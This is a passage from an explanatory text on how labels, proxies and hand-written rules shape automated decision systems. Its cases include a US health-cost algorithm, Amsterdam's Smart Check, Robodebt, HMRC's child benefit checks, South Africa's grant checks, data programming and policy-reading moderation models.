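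Those accuracy figures depend on treating the direct judgments as correct. If the feature reports were the standard, the models trained on them would presumably score higher. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge. Wrongly finding a violation may harm the person wearing the skirt, whereas misdescribing the skirt is only a factual error. If a wrongful finding is k times as bad as a missed violation, it makes sense to find a violation only when its probability is above k/(k + 1). This threshold rises from one half when k is 1 to three quarters when k is 3. An annotator who is 60% sure that a skirt is short could then reasonably call it short and still find no violation.

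None of the twelve features had a definite test, such as whether a hem is above the knee. Whether a skirt is "short" or a dog is "large" depends on how people apply the word, and whoever writes such a code presumably expects ordinary readers to apply it. The stricter labels settle more of the doubtful cases against the person, and it is hard to see how the text requires that. A defender of the feature reports could reply that the code bans short skirts with no exception for doubtful ones, so an annotator who lets a borderline skirt pass has softened the rule, and may soften it more for some wearers than for others. That objection would be strong if the features had definite tests.

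For a system that takes over an existing human process, direct judgments are the better target, because training on feature reports would make enforcement harsher without anyone deciding that it should be. But this argument supports the existing process only as a starting point, and an organisation may have good reasons to want a stricter one. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is correct to find the facts before applying the rule. They observe that juries usually return a verdict without first reporting what they found.

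An organisation that already has feature reports could try to restore the benefit of the doubt by raising the threshold. It would need some direct judgments to know how far to raise it, since the gap for meals and dogs was at least twice that for clothing and comments. One threshold still could not correct every item, because items whose facts were equally disputed did not always have equally disputed verdicts.

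Meta's reviewers mark violations of a policy, so their labels are direct judgments, whatever their other faults. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that building verdicts out of factual labels is standard practice, but it is hard to establish how often other companies do this because few developers disclose what they asked their annotators. Written guidelines don't remove the problem. In the prescriptive approach of Röttger and colleagues, annotators might report whether a comment fits a detailed definition of hate speech, which is a different question from whether the platform's rules forbid it.

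### Cost in place of need

Developers often take labels from existing records rather than having people judge the examples for the purpose. The record serves as a proxy label, a quantity used in place of the one that matters. The best-known case comes from American health care.

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

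The product used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The score predicted cost well. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who tested the model against its own label would have seen little sign of racial bias. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%.

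The gap arises because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They could not tell from their data how much each one contributed. Whatever the obstacle, sick people who get less care have lower bills, so they appear healthier in the data the model uses. A more accurate forecast of the bills would reproduce the same gap.

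To measure how far this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a deployed model would have to predict, so the result shows the size of the problem, not what a better label would achieve.

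To see what a better label could do, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
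| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well even on the outcomes it had not been trained to predict. A developer comparing the three on overall performance could have justified choosing any of them, but the share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

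Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the company behind the product, called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data elements other than cost to choose patients. Doctors at this hospital did have a say in who enrolled. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores, so the other information had done little to correct the score.

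The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

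Cost was the industry's usual label, and these programmes exist partly to save money, so choosing it was not careless. Cost prediction has remained in use. UCLA's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* registers a trial in a programme whose stated goal is to reduce patients' use of care, and which adopted a new enrolment method in December 2024. For that goal, a forecast of spending is closer to what the organisers want to know. It becomes misleading when they read a list of the patients expected to be most expensive as a list of those most in need.

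### Arrests and foster care

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant would commit another crime. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers commonly train risk models on court data that instead record whether the police arrested the person again. These labels count an unsolved offence as good behaviour and the arrest of an innocent person as a crime.

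Suppose that 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that the police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other. The recorded rearrest rates will be 18% and 9%. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people from the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Using a single threshold for both neighbourhoods cannot correct this, because the police miss a different share of reoffenders in each.

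In child welfare, the recorded outcome is too narrow. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to an American hotline, a call worker decides whether a social worker should visit the home. The call worker needs to judge whether the child is at risk, but deployed screening models predict whether the authorities will eventually remove the child and place them in foster care. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found that call workers treated some cases as high-risk when models trained on placement did not. A family with a history of substance abuse, for example, may need a visit even though removal is unlikely.

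If call workers adopted the model's criterion, the agency would mainly investigate families it was going to separate. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that this would put children who could be protected by other kinds of help at greater risk, and that families might come to see the agency as an adversary.

A child whom social workers protected at home gets the same placement label as a child who was never at risk. Call workers' concern about a child doesn't prove that the child was in danger, and past expert decisions are often mistaken, but the label would have this flaw even if both were accurate.

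Successful help makes this worse, because it changes the outcome the model learns from. If visits prevent harm in a certain kind of family, the records will show little harm there, and the model will give such families low scores. An agency that relied on those scores might stop the visits that had kept the children safe. Guerdan and colleagues call these changes intervention effects, and note that models that don't account for them underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

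### Outcomes known only for chosen cases

Courts and child-welfare agencies also have the problem of selective labels, where an outcome is recorded only if someone's decision made it observable. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether that person would have reoffended on bail. Similarly, there are findings from a home visit only if a call worker ordered one, and a medical test result only if a doctor requested the test.

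Suppose a judge must decide whether to detain or release 100 defendants whose files look identical. Forty of them behave threateningly in court, which the files don't mention. If released, 24 of those 40 would reoffend, as would 6 of the other 60. The judge, who can see how they behave, detains the 40 and releases the 60. The records then contain outcomes only for the 60 released, 6 of whom reoffended, so a model trained on those records gives everyone with such a file a 10% risk. If a court used that score to release all 100 defendants, 30 would reoffend, three times as many as the model predicted.

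The court needs P(reoffends | file), but the records give P(reoffends | file, released). The two are equal only if the judge's decision is unrelated to risk among people with the same file. If the judge is good at picking out the safer defendants, those released will be less likely to reoffend than their files suggest, and the two probabilities will differ.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by weighting. If call workers investigate one in four reports of some kind, each result can be counted four times to stand in for the three that are missing. This requires the data to include the factors the workers based their choices on, which was not the case for the judge in the example. It also requires some results for every kind of report. If call workers never investigate one kind, there are no results to weight, and the model has to extrapolate from other kinds. As De-Arteaga and colleagues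 point out, this can easily happen where experts are most confident, because they then make the same decision every time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

After unusually careful preparation, Amsterdam tried out a model called Smart Check in its live welfare system. The model used labels from past investigations to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an analysis of the code, documents and aggregate results that the city gave to journalists. Officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those they investigated, avoid bias and do better than caseworkers.

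Smart Check could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so being wrongly flagged could be distressing even for someone who later received the benefit.

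The city wanted to find applications that were likely to be incorrect. The labels, drawn from past investigations, recorded whether a case had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also a selected group, with more than half of the training examples labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

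That difference matters for the threshold, which the city set at 0.56. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases were positive, that the true share among new applications was 7%, and that positive and negative cases otherwise looked the same in both groups. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the rarer positives gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of 9%. Most applicants just above the threshold would then be false positives. To reach a true probability of 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The figures are idealised, since 7% is the share that staff flagged and may not be the share that deserved it, but they show how much a score can differ from the true probability.

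The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. It compared groups by the share of all their members whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. This share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. By another common measure, the share of flags that were wrong, the model did worse for Dutch applicants, at 40% compared with 33% for the others.

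The model does not seem to have simply copied the caseworkers' prejudice. In the existing process, applicants with a non-Dutch nationality appeared less likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly investigated, and women appeared more likely than men. Because the model's bias differed from that of the process it was meant to replace, officials could not have predicted it just by studying their staff's overall error rates.

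The engineers responded by reweighting the training data. Among the "investigation worthy" cases, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. On the earlier applications, this removed almost all of the difference in false positives between Western and non-Western applicants. According to the Algorithm Register, the city expected that in the live pilot the model would treat groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and would judge applications better than a staff member.

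The mid-2023 pilot went badly. With Smart Check screening all incoming applications, the number of investigations mostly rose, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be than non-Dutch ones. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the system.

It is uncertain how much of this failure came from the labels. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low, which the city could have corrected, but found no equally simple explanation for the reversal of the bias. Reweighting could not have repaired a bad label, because it only changes how much a past verdict counts.

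The test labels had the same weakness as the training labels. In the pilot and the earlier trial, a flag counted as wrong if city staff decided that the application hadn't needed investigation, so the results would not have revealed a mistake that the staff also made. The pilot was therefore a fair test of whether Smart Check could predict how Amsterdam's staff would judge new applications, and Smart Check did that poorly. The pilot was a weaker test of whether it could identify applications that were actually incorrect.

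### Checking and combining proxies

Developers can fairly reply that they have to use proxies, because no database contains a column for "need for care" or "risk to the child". Health has many dimensions, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise way to measure it. Guerdan and colleagues regard even annotators' ratings of toxic comments as a proxy for toxicity. If every label is a proxy, the useful question is how closely a particular one matches its target, which developers can investigate.

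A simple first check is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child-welfare models. You imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and consider what would still worry you. A perfect forecast of medical costs would still rank an ill person who gets little care below an equally ill person who gets more. A perfect prediction of foster care placement would still give a low score to a child who needs help at home. The test needs no data, but somebody has to know how the records are made.

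Testing a model against outcomes other than the one it was trained to predict gives firmer evidence. A child-welfare agency could train a model on placement and then check how well its scores predict hospital admissions or later reports of abuse. The audit of the health-cost product did this by comparing its cost scores with measures of illness.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) sets out what such a comparison needs to detect bias between groups. Testing a model only against its own proxy can hide the bias, as the cost figures did. The second measure must depend on the thing that matters and have no separate connection to group membership. If the thing that matters is illness, equally ill Black and White patients should have the same distribution of values on the second measure. If the same model score then corresponds to different values of that measure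 in the two groups, it also corresponds to different levels of illness.

The number of chronic conditions doesn't fully meet this requirement, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness. In the health-cost audit, this undiagnosed illness would have made Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap was probably larger than the measured one. The laboratory results support the same conclusion and depend less on a doctor's opinion, but they too exist only for patients who were tested.

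Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one. Mhasawade and colleagues show that a noisy second measure can hide a real difference, and two measures can share a bias. For example, checking a model of rearrest against reconviction would prove little about policing, since both normally begin with an arrest. Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that two possible fixes, giving the model each person's group or training a separate model for each group, can make it more accurate on a biased proxy and so less fair on the outcome that matters.

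When there is no suitable second measure, developers can do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how wrong the proxy would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the recorded rates of 18% and 9% are compatible with identical behaviour if the police catch offenders twice as often in the neighbourhood with the higher rate. Someone who knows the local police would have to judge whether that is plausible, because the calculation can't show it.

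A label can also combine proxies, as the one that joined health and cost did. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose combining recorded outcomes with experts' past decisions, even where only one expert saw each case. They train a model to predict the decisions and find the cases it predicts with near certainty. They then test whether that certainty rests on the decisions of many experts or only a few. Where many experts appear to agree, the method uses their decision as the label, and elsewhere it keeps the recorded outcome. In child-welfare data, this significantly improved precision for the at-risk cases that the placement label missed. It also labels the kinds of report that call workers consistently decline to investigate, which have no recorded outcomes.

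The combined label is closer to the truth on average if, in the cases where experts agree, their decisions match the truth more often than the recorded outcomes do. No analysis of the same records can confirm this, because experts may agree through shared knowledge or shared prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred decisions across demographic groups, but they regard this as a warning sign, not as proof either way.

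The most direct remedy for selective labels is to collect some of the missing outcomes. A welfare office could investigate a small random sample of the applications that neither its staff nor its model had flagged, to learn what both were missing. But this would subject people to intrusive checks without any particular reason to suspect them. A court could hardly release defendants at random to improve its data. In such cases, a developer has to rely on assumptions about the people whose outcomes are unknown.

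## Rules that people write in advance

Unlike a set of labelled examples, a rule states outright what the software should do. Suppose an agency pays a benefit to parents who live in the country, and its programmers write:

```
if weeks_abroad >= 12:
    suspend_payment(claim)
else:
    continue_payment(claim)
```

To decide a claim, the software looks up the parent's travel record, calculates the weeks abroad from the departure and return dates, compares the total with 12 and carries out one of the two actions. The programmers also have to choose a default action for cases where no other instruction applies or the software lacks the facts to choose. If a record shows a departure but no return, for instance, the software could count every week since the departure as time abroad, or ignore the record and keep paying.

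A parent whose payments stop may get the same letter for any of three reasons. Perhaps the law allows absences of up to 26 weeks, so the 12-week limit is wrong and cuts off people who qualify. Perhaps the limit is right, but the record lacks the parent's flight home. Or perhaps the limit and the record are both right, but the parent spent 13 weeks at a foreign hospital with a sick child, a case nobody considered when writing the rule. The agency would have to change the limit in the first case, correct the record in the second, and decide in the third whether the rule should make an exception.

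### Robodebt: right facts, wrong rule

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, while tax records cover a whole year. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government checked the earnings people had reported against their tax records to find those who had reported too little. Where it had no payslips, it divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

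Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then studies and claims a benefit for the second half. The benefit, using invented rates, is $560 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, first half of the year | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, second half of the year | $0 | $1,000 |
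| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | $560 | $110 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight, second half | $560 | $560 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The student did earn $26,000 that year and truthfully reported earning nothing while on the benefit. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that the student earned that income evenly across the year.

That assumption works for someone with a steady wage. But Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, argued in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it was unlikely to hold for the many recipients who didn't work standard full-time hours. It was especially unsuitable for students because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide.

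In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, which is roughly $4,000 each.

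### Child benefit: a sound rule on incomplete records

With some exceptions, claimants must live in the UK to receive British child benefit, but some move abroad without telling HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it. In 2025, HMRC began searching travel records for them on a large scale. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of what followed.

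The Home Office compared the list of claimants with passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and gave HMRC the names of those who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The airline data had known flaws. They recorded who intended to fly, including people who then cancelled. They also left out ferries and trains, so a family that flew to France and came home through the Channel Tunnel still seemed to be away. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned across the land border from Ireland also seemed to be away.

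HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, and dropped the case if they found any. Those staff were not available when the full rollout began in August 2025. HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, and moved it to the end of the process. It then suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and asked claimants to prove that they lived in the UK.

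| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by tax records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, the 527 people cleared by tax records never lost a payment. In the rollout, 5,327 people lost payments and got their money back only after HMRC reintroduced a simpler version of the check in the autumn. Tax records helped because their gaps are unrelated to how people travel, so someone whose return flight is missing from the travel data can still appear in the payroll system. The check can't help the self-employed, though, because the payroll system doesn't cover them.

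Estimates of how many people had their child benefit wrongly suspended vary. The watchdog's announcement, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a figure of over 8,000, which appears to exclude people cleared by tax records. Including them gives 14,156, or 59% of all suspensions. Either figure may include some people who no longer qualified, because HMRC had by then begun to let claimants confirm their residence by telephone without documents. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports HMRC's count in January 2026 as 17,000 restored payments, though some may have stopped again after further enquiries.

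HMRC's rules were arguably at fault too. The residence requirement was sound, but suspending payments before asking people for information was a poor default when the records had known gaps. Either better records or a better default would have prevented most of the harm, and the default is easier to change. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments, restored the early tax check, and added ferry and rail data.

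HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated process, suspended the payments. But the procedure called for suspension at the start of every enquiry, so having a person carry out that step apparently added little protection.

### "No vehicles in the park"

The parent at the foreign hospital illustrates a problem that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in 1958. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general word has a core of settled cases surrounded by doubtful ones, about which even people who know the language well can disagree.

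In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart explained why more careful drafting can't eliminate doubtful cases. People who write a rule cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, they may have banned vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, without considering how much quiet to give up so that a child can enjoy an electric toy car.

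Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that even when a rule's wording clearly covers a case, it can be doubtful whether the rule should apply. Suppose veterans want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule was probably not meant to keep it out.

A park keeper who is unsure whether a ban on vehicles covers one displayed as a memorial can think about what the ban is for and telephone the council. Conventional software needs conditions it can measure, so its programmers might define a vehicle as anything that has a motor and weighs more than 50 kg. That definition would ban many electric wheelchairs and allow a horse and cart. The software would also apply it to cases the programmers never considered, producing results that nobody chose.

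The programmers could have the software refer some cases to a person instead of deciding them automatically. But they have to write the condition for referral in advance too, so the software refers only the kinds of case they expected to be difficult. An instruction to refer anything between 40 and 100 kg would include some of the wheelchairs but not the truck. Waiting for a person's decision can also cause harm, since a benefit claimant may have no money in the meantime and a self-driving car may be blocking the road. Language models that read a policy as text can take some account of its purpose, but none of the benefit systems described here worked that way.

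A case of this kind arose in the British travel checks. The pilot looked for absences during the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered five years, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC investigated some parents for an absence that had ended before their child was born. The procedure did not compare the dates of the absence with the child's date of birth, so accurate travel records could still lead to an investigation of parents who were entitled to every payment. HMRC has since added that comparison.

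### What counts as income in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with little or no income. The regulations set an income limit of R624 a month but did not define "income", and the government had to turn the word into something software could check.

The agency used two kinds of data matching to assess applicants. One looked for the applicant in government databases that might indicate earnings or other support, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The other checked how much money had entered the applicant's bank account that month. If the deposits exceeded R624, the agency rejected the application. When the two results conflicted, the bank check took precedence.

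Suppose a woman earns R400 from casual work, and a neighbour pays R300 into her account for her to pass on to an elderly relative. The deposits total R700, so she is over the limit. The bank's figure is correct, but most people would not call the R300 her income.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations in the High Court. Judge Twala (2025) ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that "income" means money that someone regularly receives from work, business or investments, which excludes loans, one-off gifts and money held for somebody else. He declared both the bank check and the database check unconstitutional.

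The drafters of the regulations may not have overlooked such deposits. The National Treasury defended the broad meaning in court, arguing that it made no sense to leave out substantial loans and gifts and that doing so could raise the cost of the grant by as much as R60 billion a year. Twala concluded that the government's reading was intended to reduce the number of recipients. If he was right, this part of the system is a wrong rule, like Robodebt, because the drafters meant it to reject these people. Money held for relatives is a better example of Hart's problem, since it is hard to see why anyone would want to count it as the holder's own support.

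The database check failed because the databases were unreliable, as both sides accepted, and still listed people who were no longer active. The campaigners cited a 2021 analysis suggesting that the government was wrongly rejecting about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The analysts inferred this rough estimate from how often South Africans change jobs and the age of the unemployment data, which were one to two years old. Appeals offered little help because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence.

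The bank check's monthly total cannot show whether a payment is regular, what it is for or whether the recipient has a legal right to it, all of which matter under Twala's definition. To apply that definition, the government would need more information about each deposit, or a person to ask about it, rather than just a one-line change to the code. It will also be unclear whether some payments are "regular", such as those to a gardener who finds work in two months out of three.

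The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled three months later. About 8 million people were receiving the grant at the time.

Accounts of such cases often describe the software as AI. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), for example, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley draws lessons for AI from the South African system, though the checks he describes are automated searches of bank and government records. The Australian, British and South African systems consisted mostly of rules and data matching, and none used a trained model to make the decisions.

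Rules that people write in advance are still relevant to how narrow AI systems depend on people, since many of those systems run partly or wholly on such rules. Rules also make the human contribution easier to see, because no training comes between what a person wrote and what the software does. The underlying mistakes are much the same in rule-based and trained systems. South Africa's software used deposits as a proxy for income, just as the American health-care model used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it.

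### Rules that write labels

People can also use rules to label a model's training data. In *Data Programming* (2016), Alexander Ratner and colleagues proposed that experts write short labelling rules instead of labelling examples one by one. O'Reilly's *Hand Labeling Considered Harmful* gives an example. To train a model to recognise whether a patient had surgery, an expert might write a rule that labels a medical transcript "surgery" if it contains the word "anaesthesia".

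Such rules are often wrong, so the experts write several and run them all on a large collection of unlabelled transcripts. An algorithm estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. The algorithm then combines the rules' outputs into a probability for each transcript, giving more weight to the rules with higher estimated accuracy, and a model trains on those probabilities. The trained model can use other words in the transcript, so it may detect an operation that all the rules missed.

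The accuracy of rules can be estimated from how often they agree, without knowing any of the right answers. In a simplified case with three rules, A, B and C, suppose that each rule always answers "surgery" or "no surgery", is right more often than not, is equally accurate for both answers, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. If A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of transcripts. If C is right 70% of the time, it agrees with A in 66% of transcripts and with B in 62%.

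The algorithm sees only these three rates of agreement. Writing g for a rate of agreement and p for an accuracy, it can work backwards:

(2p_A − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1) / (2g_BC − 1)

The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so p_A is 0.9, which is correct. The same calculation gives the right accuracies for B and C.

The result depends on the rules making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that rule A looks for "anaesthesia" and rule B for "operating theatre". Both wrongly label a transcript "surgery" when it mentions a cancelled operation, and both miss minor surgery that the doctor describes in other words. Each is right only 70% of the time, but they agree on 95% of transcripts because they mostly fail on the same ones. Rule C, which looks for a surgeon's bill, is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so it agrees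 with each of them on 66% of transcripts.

| Rule | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: mentions "anaesthesia" | 70% | 97% |
| B: mentions "operating theatre" | 70% | 97% |
| C: surgeon's bill on file | 90% | 67% |

The formula treats the agreement between A and B as evidence that both are reliable, and gives C, the best rule, less weight because it disagrees with them. If half of the transcripts involve surgery, the algorithm assigns a probability of more than 99% to the shared answer whenever A and B both contradict C, but that answer is right only 21% of the time. The model then trains on these labels and learns to label cancelled operations as surgery.

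Ratner and colleagues' method lets people who write rules declare that two rules are similar, so that the algorithm does not count their agreement twice. But somebody has to notice the connection, which is obvious for two rules about operating-room vocabulary and much less obvious for two rules by different experts who learned the same mistaken convention.

An O'Reilly article argues that a model is often better off with ten times as many slightly noisier labels. One of its writers runs a company that sells labelling software, but the arithmetic supports the claim when labels are flipped at random. More labels don't correct a mistake that the labelling rules share, because running the same rules on more transcripts repeats it.

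### What makes rules easier to correct

The best argument for rules is that people can read them, dispute them and correct the specific wording they object to. Twala's order, for example, inserts "or at the offices of the Agency" into a regulation that had allowed only online applications, and deletes "not" from the one that barred new evidence on appeal. A trained model has no such wording for a court to change. Amsterdam's engineers had to adjust their welfare model indirectly, by reweighting its training data.

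Rules can also help explain individual decisions. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could show a doctor which of its rules had led to its advice. Rules that produce labels have the same advantage. If a hospital finds that cancelled operations have been labelled as surgeries, its staff can look for the rule responsible, edit it and relabel the whole collection in minutes. With hand labels, they would have to ask the annotators for their reasons, and O'Reilly points out that there is often no record of who the annotators were.

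Being able to read a rule helps little when it has been applied to wrong facts. A British parent who understood the residence requirement perfectly could still have had to produce travel tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor because an airline's data did not show the journey home. To contest such a decision, people need to see the record behind it and be able to add evidence, which South Africa's appeal rules did not allow.

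A mistake in a written rule can go uncorrected even when it is easy to find. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could have shown that Robodebt's averaging gave wrong answers. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

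## Policies in plain language that a model reads and applies

People can read and edit a rule, but programmers first have to turn words such as "vehicle" into conditions that software can check. A trained classifier can handle wording that nobody listed in advance, but it contains no text to edit. Some newer systems give a language model the written policy together with each post, in an attempt to combine both advantages. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used tool for moderating online comments, as part of a broader move to language models.

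### What changes when the policy is part of the input

An ordinary classifier learns only from labels and, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, is never given the safety policy itself. If a forum that bans threats decides to allow threats against fictional characters, its staff have to relabel the affected posts and retrain the classifier. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) reports that this typically takes weeks for systems that handle images and video as well as text.

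Staff first write the policy in plain language. For each new post, software combines the policy and the post into a single input for the model, which returns a verdict. The verdict may be just 1 for a violation or 0 for none, or it may also include the number of the broken rule and a short reason. Separate software then acts on the verdict, as it does with an ordinary classifier's score.

An ordinary classifier calculates score = f(post), with the policy implicit in f, while a policy-reading model calculates score = f(post, policy). Staff can change the policy without changing f, so the forum could add its exception for fictional characters in one sentence, and the model would read it with the next post.

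A plain-language policy is easier to change, but applying it takes more computing power, because the model is usually larger and has to process the policy for every decision. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

### One rule and three posts

Suppose a forum's whole policy on threats is "Remove posts that threaten violence", and three people write:

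- "If my landlord lets himself in again, he'll be leaving in an ambulance."
- "Someone should break that referee's legs."
- "My ex texted me 'I will burn your house down'. How do I report this?"

The policy doesn't settle whether a threat can be conditional, whether it includes urging others to be violent, or whether it matters who made it. The model will return a verdict on each post anyway. Staff then add three sentences, one at a time:

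1. "A threat is a statement that someone will be hurt or their property destroyed, even if this depends on a condition."
2. "Leave up posts that quote a threat in order to report or condemn it."
3. "Calls for other people to commit violence also count as threats."

If the model follows the text, the outcomes change as follows.

| Post | Original rule | After sentence 1 | After sentence 2 | After sentence 3 |
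|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | unclear | removed | removed | removed |
| Referee | unclear | left up | left up | removed |
| Text from an ex | unclear | removed | left up | left up |

Sentence 1 settles how to treat the landlord post but also removes a victim's request for help, which sentence 2 restores. These changes don't require anyone to label hundreds of conditional or quoted threats, but someone still has to notice that the definition covers victims' posts and decide whether angry football fans should be able to write such things about referees.

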